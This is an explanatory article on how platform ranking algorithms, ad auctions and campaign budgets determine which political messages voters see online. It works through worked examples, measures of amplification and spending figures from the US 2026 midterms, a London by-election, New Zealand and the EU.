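# How money and algorithms decide which political messages voters see online

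## How political messages reach voters on online platforms

Parties and candidates campaign on platforms run by a handful of companies, including Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Google (which also owns YouTube), X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok. Anyone can post a political message on a social network for free, but voters may not see it. Most users have more posts waiting than they could look through in one sitting, so the platform's software chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. Posts that appear without payment are called organic posts, and their position depends on how the platform ranks the user's feed. In many countries, campaigns can also pay the platform to show their messages as ads. The platform selects ads through an ad auction, an automatic contest it runs each time a user could see an ad.

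In an election, money and algorithms both affect which messages voters see. Their effects are hard to separate because the platform's predictions about its users help decide who sees ads as well as unpaid posts. For example, a city council candidate might have a thirty-second video about bus fares and a Facebook Page with 4,000 followers.

### The organic route

She uploads the video to her Page and pays nothing. When one of her followers opens Facebook, a recommender system assembles the feed. This software predicts how a user will respond to each available item and sorts the items accordingly. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, the software first gathers all posts from the follower's friends, groups and followed Pages, except those Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500 posts. Other models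 then predict how the follower would react to each one, and the system uses the predictions to give each post a relevance score and rank it.

The predictions draw on the user's past behaviour, the post and its author. For the bus-fare video, the signals include how often this follower has commented on the Page and how long he usually watches videos, how many comments the video has and whether fact-checkers have rated it false, and how many people follow the Page. Meta says it uses thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models. The models estimate the chance that the user will comment, share, keep watching or hide the post, and some use survey answers to estimate whether he would find it worth his time. The result is only an ordering of posts. The system then makes it less likely that several posts from one Page appear in a row, inserts recommended posts from elsewhere, and adds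 the ads last.

It is easier to see how the predictions combine into one score on X, because the company has published its code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version, which started from roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half from accounts the user followed. The score was a weighted sum of the predicted responses. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, and other reactions had their own weights.

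Suppose the model gives the candidate's explanation of bus fares a 1% chance of a reply, a 2% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. Its score on these three responses is 0.135 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.205. A rival's slogan, with chances of 0.2%, 4% and 20%, scores 0.027 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.167 and ranks lower. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of only 5.0, compared with the 13.5 used here. If only that weight changes and the predictions of user behaviour stay the same, the explanation's score drops to 0.12 and the slogan ranks higher at 0.15.

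The video can also reach people beyond the 4,000 followers. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system that draws on public posts from Pages a user may not follow and ranks them in much the same way. Users can switch to a feed that shows only the accounts they follow, newest post first, which researchers call a reverse-chronological or chronological feed.

### The paid route

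The candidate may prefer to buy ads rather than rely on the ranking to reach her voters. If she lives in the EU, she cannot buy political ads from Meta or Google, which stopped selling them there in October 2025. Elsewhere, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires her to pass an authorisation process and comply with national law. She then sets a budget, a bidding strategy and an optimisation goal, the three main settings covered in Meta's *Bidding*. She also describes the people she wants to reach, such as adults between 25 and 50 who live in the city. Choosing this audience is called targeting.

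Her ad then enters auctions against ads for shops, games and perhaps her rivals. The result depends on her bid and on the platform's prediction of how each user will respond. If 100,000 people fit her description and her budget covers 20,000, the platform's ad delivery algorithm determines which 20,000 see the video.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), known as the TTPA, defines targeting and ad delivery separately. Targeting techniques address an ad to particular people or exclude them, while ad-delivery techniques use automated processing of personal data to increase an ad's circulation, reach or visibility. According to the preamble, the effect of delivery can differ from what the sponsor intended. A candidate's unpaid post may count as political advertising under the regulation, but a platform that carries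 the post without payment is not providing a political advertising service, so the duties on providers of such services do not apply.

Campaigns combine paid and organic distribution. They pay to show an organic post to more people, or hire influencers to spread a message outside the ad auction. An ad can also increase organic reach later, because if it persuades a resident to follow the candidate's Page, the platform can include the candidate's future posts in that person's feed at no further cost to the campaign.

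### Counting what voters see

An impression is one showing of an ad or post on one screen, though platforms count impressions differently. Meta counts the times an ad was on screen, while Google's count includes times when only part of the ad appears, such as a business name in Google Maps. Reach is the number of different people who saw the message at least once. Meta's reach figures are estimates, and its newer documentation defines reach by the number of accounts, while the older version used the number of people.

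CPM is the cost per thousand impressions. Meta's *Ad Campaign Group Insights* also includes the cost of reaching a thousand accounts, which can be much higher. If a candidate spends $600 on 60,000 impressions among 20,000 people, her CPM is $10, but she pays $30 per thousand people reached. A rival who spends the same on 60,000 impressions among 40,000 people also has a CPM of $10 but pays only $15 per thousand people reached. Some studies use CPM to mean the cost per thousand people reached, so two published CPMs may not be comparable.

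Outsiders can check part of this in an ad library, a platform's public archive of political ads. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the company's library shows spending, reach and the funder for ads about elections, politics or social issues for seven years, whether or not the ad is still running. Libraries usually give spending and impressions as ranges rather than exact figures. A separate Meta dataset, open to approved researchers, shows the targeting options that political advertisers have selected in more than 120 countries since August 2020. The first archived ads were due to start being removed on 24 May 2025, according to an update to Leathern's *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (2018). The political archive covers only ads, so the candidate's unpaid video does not appear there, however many people saw it.

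### Amplified compared with what?

Politicians across the political spectrum accuse platforms of amplifying their opponents, but "amplification" has no universal definition, as EU DisinfoLab (2025), a research group that studies disinformation, points out. In the research literature, algorithmic amplification usually means the extra reach that a post gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline, so the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists several possible baselines, including a chronological feed, a random selection of posts and an earlier version of the same recommender.

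How much a ranked feed amplifies a candidate depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that in one week the feed shows her posts to 300 of every 1,000 users in her city. A chronological feed would have shown them to 200, so the ranking amplified them by 50%. A feed of posts drawn at random from the whole platform would have shown them to 100, which makes the amplification 200%. Last year's ranking would have shown them to 400, so compared with that, the platform has cut her visibility by a quarter. She can therefore claim suppression and her opponent favouritism, both with correct figures.

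Most political studies measure the effect of algorithmic ranking against a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) could do this with unusual rigour because Twitter had kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed since 2016. The study compared them with a sample of 4% on the personalised, ranked feed, and counted a tweet as seen when at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. A score of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see a set of tweets, and 100% means that users of the ranked feed were twice as likely to see them. The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people on the chronological feed still received tweets that the people they followed had found through the ranked feed and shared.

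A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the visibility of the accounts a user follows as proportional to how many posts each makes. On that model, among people who follow both, a candidate whose staff post ten times a day gets five times the impressions of one who posts twice. Campaigns can therefore gain reach in a chronological feed by paying staff to post more. Chronological timelines are also open to spam, as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) notes.

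Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can hide amplification, because past algorithms have partly shaped which accounts users follow. Lum and Lazovich (2023) demonstrate this in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, by simulating 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking gives some accounts a boost unrelated to relevance, and each user has a 5% chance of following any account shown. After 50 rounds, they compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. When the ranking was neutral for those 50 rounds and a strong boost began only afterwards, the favoured accounts got about four times as many impressions as under the chronological feed. When the same boost had applied from the start, the comparison showed no amplification, because users already followed the favoured accounts and the chronological feed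 was full of them too. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that real people do not follow accounts at random, but the mechanism does not depend on that. In such a comparison, a politician whom the ranking has favoured for years may therefore appear to be merely popular.

The chronological baseline remains in use because it is a good way to answer the narrower question of what ranking adds today, given whom people already follow. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used 1,120 accounts controlled by AI agents to compare X's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court*, the baseline fits Facebook less well than platforms with one central feed and a clear set of followed accounts.

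Even with an agreed baseline, measured amplification depends on whether the unit is a party or an individual politician. Huszár and colleagues found an amplification of 176% for the British Conservatives as a group and 112% for Labour, but no statistically significant link between party and amplification among individual politicians. Overlapping audiences can produce such a result. For example, if four politicians each reach 100 people in a chronological feed and 200 in a ranked feed, each has an amplification of 100%. If two of them belong to one party, share the same 100 chronological readers, and reach separate groups of 200 through ranking, their party's audience grows from 100 people to 400, a gain of 300%. If the other two belong to another party and have separate chronological readers but reach the same 200 people through ranking, their party's audience does not grow.

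### Three standards of fairness

A difference in views between two sides does not by itself show that anything is unfair. The preamble to the European Union regulation names several interests that can conflict, including equal opportunities in the electoral process and the right to receive information in a pluralistic way. Three standards of fairness cover most of the dispute. Equal price means that rival campaigns pay the same to reach the same voters. The equal means standard requires campaign budgets to be similar or capped. Broad exposure means that voters see messages from across the political range.

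Suppose that two candidates for mayor both pay $10 per thousand impressions to reach the same voters, but one has $50,000 to spend and the other has $5,000. The first gets 5 million impressions and the second gets 500,000, so the contest meets the standard of equal price but not that of equal means. Now suppose that the city caps spending at $5,000 each, but the platform's predictions lead it to charge one candidate $10 and the other $20 per thousand impressions for the same voters. The candidates have equal means, but one gets twice as many impressions. Finally, suppose that budgets and prices are both equal, and each candidate targets only known supporters. Neither candidate is at a disadvantage, but no voter sees ads from both.

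Responsibility for these standards differs as well. The platform largely controls price, since it designs the auction. Budgets are a matter for legislators, and the EU regulation leaves national campaign finance rules unchanged. Broad exposure is the hardest standard to impose because it depends on targeting, delivery and ranking together, and also on whom people choose to follow. A feed that spreads attention evenly may show users posts they do not care for. Lum and Lazovich suggest tracking inequality of exposure alongside reader satisfaction, so that a gain in one does not hide a loss in the other.

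They also consider a different test, under which a message's exposure should be proportional to the audience receptive to it. A party with ten times the supporters would then deserve roughly ten times the views. This test is hard to apply because the obvious measure of the receptive audience is the number of followers, which the ranking has already influenced.

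## Who spends money on online political ads, and how much

Political advertisers in the United States spent a record $12.06 billion on the 2025–26 elections, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). This was the first time a midterm cycle, in which voters elect Congress but no president, cost more than a presidential one.

Most of that money went to television. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact, which produced the count, had forecast the split in June in its *Political Projection Report* (2026). Out of a projected $11.6 billion, it expected $5.6 billion to go to broadcast television, $1.4 billion to cable, $2.6 billion to connected TV (streaming services watched on a television set) and $1.6 billion to digital platforms. The digital category includes Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X, according to Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected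 to set new advertising record* (2025). On that forecast, digital platforms would receive about 14% of the money, or about $1.7 billion of the final total.

Broadcast and cable television received about 61% of political ad spending up to 28 October 2026, down from nearly 72% in the 2022 cycle, according to AdImpact data reported in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* (Katz, 2026). Spending on streaming ads more than doubled and overtook spending on cable.

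These totals are uncertain. Katz (2026), in *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $11.21 Billion*, notes that AdImpact does not adjust for inflation, and that its late-October figure included airtime that campaigns had reserved but not yet used. The final total was 8% above that of 2024, and inflation of 3% a year would explain about six of those eight points. Three days after AdImpact announced its $11.21 billion total, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university tracker, put spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion.

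### Parties, candidates and outside groups

Nationally, the two parties had similar amounts to spend. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives totals of $5.51 billion for Republican campaigns, party committees and allied issue groups, and $5.11 billion for the Democratic side. Individual races were often far more lopsided. According to the Wesleyan tracker, 93% of ad spending in Georgia's Senate race between 12 and 25 October favoured the Democrats, compared with only a third in Texas. Seven states accounted for nearly half of the money, and the Texas Senate race alone cost $600 million.

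Much of the spending came from outside groups, which candidates do not run. The best known are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) adds up filings to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US campaign finance regulator, for 474 House and Senate races. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on these races, and the candidates raised $3.33 billion. Outside groups spent more than candidates raised in Senate races ($2.37 billion compared with $1.29 billion), but less in House races ($1.33 billion compared with $2.04 billion).

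Of the 929 outside groups, the five largest spent $1.36 billion, or 37% of the total. The biggest, SLF PAC, spent $352 million, nearly all of it to oppose candidates. The 25 largest individual donors gave these groups at least $1.03 billion. FEC filings identify who has money, but they do not separate online ads from other spending, so they do not show how much went to Meta or Google. Semblen also counted online ads and found 5,370 from sponsors on the Democratic side and 4,080 from the Republican side. These counts do not measure spending, because a single ad can cost $50 or $1 million.

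### Online spending in New Zealand

Researchers can count online ad spending directly on platforms that run ad libraries. Mathias (2026), in *Everything we learned from a deep dive into digital advertising*, used Meta's and Google's libraries to cover the three months before New Zealand's November 2026 election. The Labour Party spent NZ$532,800 on Google ads, most of which ran on YouTube, while every other party spent between NZ$70,000 and NZ$90,000. Labour was also the largest spender on Meta. Three years earlier, the biggest online spender was Act, a much smaller party, which spent hundreds of thousands of dollars more than any rival.

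The ranking changes when spending is counted by candidate rather than by party. Among candidates' pages that spent more than NZ$1,000, National's candidates outspent Labour's. Act spent nearly NZ$39,000 on ads on the page of its leader, David Seymour, but most of them asked people to vote for the party rather than for him. Counting only a party's main account can therefore understate its spending, and counting everything spent on a candidate's page can overstate the candidate's spending if the party uses that page for its own campaign.

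In the EU, Meta counted ads about social issues as political, while Google counted only ads about parties, office-holders, candidates and referendums (Meyer 2025, *A Cross-Country Analysis of Electoral Advertising on Meta and Google*). Adding the totals from the two companies' ad libraries therefore mixes two definitions of a political ad.

### What £215,000 buys in one constituency

Campaign spending by the main UK parties is very uneven. In 2024 Labour spent £30.1 million, the Conservatives about £23 million, the Liberal Democrats £5.6 million and Reform £5.4 million. These figures cover every kind of campaigning and come from *How digital advertising broke the economics of election campaigning* (2026) by Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political ads. The group also worked out how much online advertising the campaigns bought in the October 2026 by-election in the London constituency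 of Holborn and St Pancras.

The group added up what candidates, parties, local branches and party leaders spent on Meta and YouTube, and estimated the total at about £215,000. It then assumed a CPM of £8, which it considers fairly standard for social media ads:

- £215,000 ÷ £8 × 1,000 = 26.9 million impressions, or roughly 27 million
- 26.9 million ÷ 70,302 eligible voters = 382 impressions per voter

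The volume came to 10 to 15 ads per voter on each day of the campaign. Part of it came from Reform and Restore, two right-wing parties. Who Targets Me says they spent far more than parties with no chance of winning normally would.

The result depends heavily on the assumed price. At a CPM of £12, the same money buys 17.9 million impressions, or 255 per voter. At £5 it buys 43 million, or 612 per voter. The figure is also an average over all eligible voters, and the real distribution was surely very uneven. A voter who scrolls through Instagram for two hours a day may have seen a thousand of these ads, while one without an account on either platform saw none. Some impressions also went to commuters, visitors and people living outside the constituency.

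Who Targets Me compares the cost of online ads with that of leaflets. Holborn and St Pancras has roughly 50,000 households, so delivering ten leaflets to each takes 500,000 leaflets. Printing them costs £10,000 to £25,000. At one delivery a minute, volunteers need 8,000 to 10,000 hours to distribute them, and paying them the London Living Wage would cost up to £150,000. For £200,000, a campaign can buy 25 million online impressions, 50 times the number of leaflets.

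That ratio compares £200,000 of ads with leaflets that cost a campaign at most £25,000, because volunteers deliver them for free. With equal cash budgets the gap is much smaller. The £10,000 to £25,000 that prints 500,000 leaflets would buy 1.25 to 3.1 million ad impressions, or 2.5 to 6 times as many. The ratio would be 40 or more, close to the original, only if the campaign had to pay for delivery. Online ads therefore have the largest advantage for a party with money and few volunteers. A party with thousands of active members can already reach every household cheaply.

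An impression is also a much weaker contact than a leaflet, as Who Targets Me acknowledges. A leaflet stays on the doormat until somebody picks it up, and in this constituency it could reach 1.4 voters on average, while an impression may last only a moment as someone scrolls. Neither guarantees that anyone reads the message. Volunteers going door to door can also talk to residents, find out whom they support and remind them to vote on polling day. But an online campaign can start within hours, and the candidate can increase it tenfold without recruiting anyone.

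### Do the parties that spend more win more votes?

Across EU countries, parties with a larger share of the spending on Meta ads tend to have a larger share of the vote. Fabio Votta reported this pattern in AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), after comparing election results with spending since January 2022 from Meta's ad library. He also broke down spending by political orientation in ten countries. In eight of them, centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of the total, and in Germany and Denmark they accounted for at least 70%.

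"Centrist" is a broad label here. Votta placed parties on a left–right scale from 0 to 10 and counted everything between 2.5 and 7.5 as centre-left or centre-right, which is half of the scale and includes most of Europe's traditional governing parties. These parties could dominate the ad market without spending more than their size would predict. If they won 65% of the vote and accounted for 55% of the spending, they would have spent less per vote than their rivals.

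The correlation does not show that ads win votes. Suppose one party has the support of 30% of voters and another has 10%, each spends €1 per supporter, and the ads change nobody's mind. The first party will have three times the spending and three times the votes, so spending and votes will be perfectly correlated. Votta likewise explains his result by noting that larger parties have more resources and that research finds political ads have relatively small effects. The spending data also begin in 2022 and run for several years, so some of the money may have been spent after the election it is compared with.

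American figures have the same weakness. The candidate with more money behind them won 330 of the 366 House and Senate races that Semblen examined. But incumbents and favourites attract more donations, and some donors deliberately choose likely winners. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this strategy at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which says it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. To measure how ads affect votes, researchers need cases where spending changes for reasons unrelated to a candidate's popularity.

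### What a small budget can do

The opposite argument is that online ads help small campaigns because they cost little to start. A television station broadcasts to its whole area, so a council candidate who buys a slot pays mostly to reach people who cannot vote for her, and she also has to produce a commercial. On Facebook she needs a picture or video, some text and a location. At the by-election's price of £8 per thousand impressions, £300 buys 37,500. In a ward of 7,500 voters, that is an average of five per voter if the platform keeps the ads within the ward.

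Votta found that parties representing pensioners, animal rights advocates and regional movements use targeting to reach their own constituents, and that the most common approach is to target by a single criterion, typically location. The median campaign spent only about 7% of its ad budget on ads with three or more targeting criteria. In New Zealand, many candidates spent at least a few hundred dollars on ads for their own pages.

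Low prices let a small campaign buy some visibility, but a rival with £30,000 can still buy a hundred times as many impressions. Campaigns that are already popular also need to buy less advertising. Mathias suggests this is one reason the New Zealand politician Shane Jones, who has 50,000 followers, spent NZ$12,547 on his page, while his better-known colleague Winston Peters, with 171,000, spent NZ$7,234. Jones was also standing for a local seat, unlike Peters.

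### The AI industry's campaign groups

Large budgets can also produce poor results, as the AI industry found in the 2026 midterms. Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its main donors. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the AI groups' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Like the FEC figures above, this sum is not limited to online ads.

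Other figures support the total. White gives $250 million for the crypto and AI groups together and $170 million for crypto alone, which leaves $80 million for AI. This matches Stan's figure, but the match is weak evidence because Stan's figure comes from White's tracker. Spending on the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, is a better check. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in FEC records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on them. Fortune (2026), using a separate count by the publication Transformer, had reported about $50 million by late June, with about $22 million from groups opposed to strict regulation and nearly $28 million from those in favour.

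Leading the Future's fundraising is harder to reconcile with its spending on candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. According to Stan, it ended the cycle with just over $20 million left and spent about $10 million on the general election. With the $22 million it spent in the first half of the year, that makes roughly $32 million for candidates and leaves nearly $90 million unexplained. The figures may cover different sets of affiliates, and groups also spend on staff and on ads that mention no candidate. Headlines about "war chests" can therefore greatly overstate how much is spent to reach voters in any one race.

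The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the networks spent on primaries. Despite the larger spending in his favour, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated its target, but the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

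The industry's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of Leading the Future's other general-election money went to safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The South Carolina spending alone was 6% of the final $79 million, so either the share rose in the last days or the seat was not contested under the race ratings he used.

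Nobody knows how Graham or Bores would have done without the ads, so these defeats do not show that the ads had no effect. 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans, who lost control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democratic gains to anger over AI data centres. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The spending may even have worked against its sponsors. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed after the June primaries that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters, many of whom disliked what the industry was building.

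## How an ad auction turns a budget into views

A campaign that spends $10,000 on Facebook ads buys impressions one at a time, in separate auctions, so the number of views it gets is not fixed. The price of each impression depends on who is looking at the screen, which other advertisers want to reach that person, and how the platform predicts the person will react. Meta's auction is the best documented, because the company has published its scoring formula and researchers have bought ads to see how delivery works.

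### Setting up the campaign

A candidate must choose an objective, an audience and a budget for her campaign and label it as political, according to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*. She must also keep non-political ads out of it and flag any ad with digitally created or altered media. To prevent discrimination, Meta restricts the audiences that landlords, employers and lenders can choose in the United States, Canada and Europe, but the political label doesn't bring these restrictions.

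Meta's *Bidding Overview* explains that the company uses the advertiser's objective to decide who sees an ad. If the candidate asks for link clicks, the system looks for people who are likely to click. If she asks for reach, it tries to show the ad to as many different people as possible. A pensioner who votes in every election but never clicks on ads is a poor prospect for a click campaign but a good one for a reach campaign. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, expected political advertisers to rely mostly on these two objectives.

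### How the platform bids

Most advertisers on Meta set a budget and let the platform bid for each user on their behalf. Meta does not tell them what it bid or what each user cost (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). Two rival candidates could be bidding very different amounts for the same voter without either knowing.

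Advertisers can keep some control by setting caps. Meta's *Bid Strategy* lists a bid cap, which limits the bid in any auction, and a cost cap, which sets a target for the average cost of a result, though Meta does not guarantee that it will stay within the cost cap. Either cap can leave part of the budget unspent, a serious drawback in the last week before an election, when leftover money is of little use. Ali and colleagues add that caps are hard to set well without knowing what is happening in the auction, so it is natural to give Meta only a budget.

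### How the auction scores the ads

When a user scrolls towards a slot for an ad, Meta's system gathers the ads that apply to that user and passes them through several ranking stages to the auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula that decides the winner:

**Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The bid is what the advertiser offers for a result, such as $0.50 for a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. Multiplying the two gives a value per impression, so a $0.50 bid and a 2% chance of a click make one cent. Ad quality is Meta's estimate of how good the ad is for the user, based partly on how often people hide it.

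Meta's current documentation supports the first half of this formula. Its *Bidding Overview* describes an "effective bid" calculated from the bid strategy, the bid amount and the probability of the desired result, but does not mention quality. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta staff (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), defines an ad's "total bid" as an advertiser bid plus a quality bid. The advertiser bid is the value of one impression to the advertiser, so this is the same sum with the multiplication already done. An older Facebook document, *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy*, also gives the formula, with "user value" as the last term, so the structure has stayed the same through several changes of name.

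Outsiders still cannot calculate a real ad's score, because Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers and, as Imana and colleagues note, advertisers do not see them. The predictions also keep changing. Meta (2026) reports that a new ranking model, similar in scale to a large language model, has raised the click rate on ads by 5% and conversions, such as purchases, by 3% among targeted Instagram users since late 2025. These figures cover advertising in general, not political ads specifically.

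Google ranks the display ads it places on websites and apps by similar factors, which *About the Display Network ad auction* lists as bids, campaign goals and a quality score. An advertiser can choose to pay only for conversions, and so pay nothing for impressions that don't lead to one. The bigger difference for politics is in targeting. Google lets political advertisers choose audiences only by location, age and gender, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), while Meta offers far more options. Limits like Google's may do less to prevent manipulation than they appear to, since Ali and colleagues warn that advertisers with broad audiences can end up giving the platform more influence over who sees the ad.

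### An invented example

Suppose candidates A and B both want clicks from the same voter. The platform predicts that this voter is twice as likely to click on A's ad as on B's.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| Estimated action rate | 2% | 1% |
| Bid × action rate | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Ad quality | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total value | 0.012 | 0.010 |

A wins, although B offered 60% more per click. If the auction uses a second-price rule, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. A has to match 0.010, and her ad's quality supplies 0.002 of that, so she pays $0.008 for the impression. This is a CPM of $8, or $0.40 per click.

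The second-price rule is an assumption, because Meta's *Bidding Overview* gives no pricing formula, but its guidance is consistent with a rule of this kind. The actual cost per result is usually around or below the bid, and Meta advises advertisers to bid the most they are willing to pay. That is good advice if the bid decides only whether an advertiser wins, because winners who paid their own bids would do better to offer less.

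B can still win this voter by bidding more. To beat 0.012 he must offer over $1.00 per click, since $1.00 × 1% + 0.002 = 0.012, and he then pays a CPM of about $10. That is 25% more per impression than A pays, and 2.5 times as much per click ($1.00 against $0.40), so B's penalty is larger if he wants clicks than if he only wants people to see his message. Ali and colleagues measured real price gaps between ads for rival politicians.

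Quality works as a discount. If A's ad had a quality of 0.004, she would pay a CPM of only $6. Facebook used to tell advertisers that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions". A well-funded rival can make a candidate's ads more expensive by bidding more, even in auctions the rival loses. If B raises his bid from $0.80 to $0.99 per click, he still loses, but A's CPM rises from $8 to $9.90.

### Spreading the budget over time

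A campaign with $10,000 for 30 days has about $333 a day, which buys roughly 42,000 impressions at $8 per thousand. If the system bid high in every auction, the day's money might be gone by mid-morning. Under the default setting described in Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, the system enters the ad in every relevant auction but adjusts the bid during the day to keep delivery smooth. Lower bids win only the cheaper auctions. A campaign with ten times the money and the same audience can bid higher all day and win auctions that the smaller campaign loses.

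Advertisers can switch pacing off. The system then enters the full bid in every eligible auction, and the day's budget may run out early. Meta suggests this for live events and gives election debates as an example. For candidate A this would be risky, because at a CPM of $10 her $333 would buy about 33,000 impressions and could run out before the closing statements. A candidate with $3,333 a day could reach many more people during the debate.

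Pacing also makes it harder to react to news. Each time an advertiser changes the budget, the system has to work out a new optimal bid, and the bids are worse in the meantime. Meta recommends making no more than two or three changes a day, early in the day.

### Ten times the budget

Now give A $10,000 and B $100,000, and suppose that the prices from the example hold for the whole campaign:

- A: $10,000 ÷ $8 × 1,000 = 1.25 million impressions
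- B: $100,000 ÷ $10 × 1,000 = 10 million impressions

B pays more per impression than A but still gets eight times as many impressions. The higher price reduces his total by 2.5 million, a fifth of what he could have bought at A's price. His CPM would have to be $80 to cancel out his larger budget. His lead in clicks is smaller, about 100,000 to 25,000, because a smaller share of the people who see his ad click on it. Requiring equal prices would help the poorer campaign only if it had been paying more. If a regulator forced the platform to charge both candidates $8, B's lead in impressions would grow from eightfold to tenfold.

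However, Meta warns in its *Bid Strategy* that costs can rise as an advertiser uses up the cheapest opportunities or increases the budget. Suppose a campaign in a small city can win 2 million impressions at a CPM of $5, another 2 million at $10, another 2 million at $20 and any number at $40. If each candidate had this market to himself, $10,000 would buy 2 million impressions and $100,000 would buy 6.75 million, only 3.4 times as many. Large budgets should therefore lose more of their advantage in a small constituency than in a national campaign. The estimate of 382 impressions per voter in Holborn and St Pancras is also probably too high, because it used a single price although several parties were competing for the same 70,000 voters.

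The more expensive impressions may be worth buying because they can reach different people. Ali and colleagues found that delivery favoured politically aligned users most strongly when budgets were small, since the system starts with the people it rates most relevant. A candidate with little money may reach mainly her own supporters, even if she targeted the whole city. A richer candidate can keep paying until the ad reaches voters who are less likely to agree with him. These voters are plausibly easier to persuade, but the auction data cannot be used to test this.

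### Testing, voter lists and learning

A large budget also lets a campaign compare more versions of an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of the same ad in a day. The advantage that money gives here is an inference from statistics. To distinguish a click rate of 1.2% from one of 1.0% at the usual thresholds (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a campaign needs about 43,000 impressions of each version, which cost around $340 at a CPM of $8. Testing ten versions costs $3,400, which is a third of A's budget and 3.4% of B's. Voters still see the ads during the test, but A will have spent much of her campaign showing people the weaker versions.

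New versions of an ad may also help a campaign avoid a penalty for repetition. The older Facebook guide counted repetition of the ad among the components of user value, presumably as a negative one. If Meta still does this, a campaign's scores will fall when it shows the same few ads to the same voters for weeks, unless it can afford to replace them.

Voter lists are another, less certain advantage. A campaign can upload names, addresses, emails or phone numbers to a Meta tool called Custom Audiences, which matches them to accounts. It can also ask Meta to find users similar to those on the list. A party that has spent years collecting supporters' details has more to upload. In 2019, Ali and colleagues noted that Meta offered the tool only to advertisers with some history of running and paying for ads, which disadvantaged newcomers. But some lists are free, such as the one the same researchers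 built from North Carolina's public voter records, which include party registration. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that Facebook made targeting more democratic, because campaigns could use its data about voters instead of building their own. No study cited here measures how much of a rich campaign's advantage comes from its lists.

A larger budget also gives the delivery system more results to learn from. Meta puts new ad sets (groups of ads with shared settings) through a learning phase. Meta's *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info* includes a "fail" status for ad sets that do not produce enough results to leave the phase, and a significant edit restarts it. Loomer, who writes about Facebook advertising, reports in *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?* that Meta's documentation sets the threshold at 50 results in seven days, though he had briefly seen a threshold of 10 results in three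 days in his own account.

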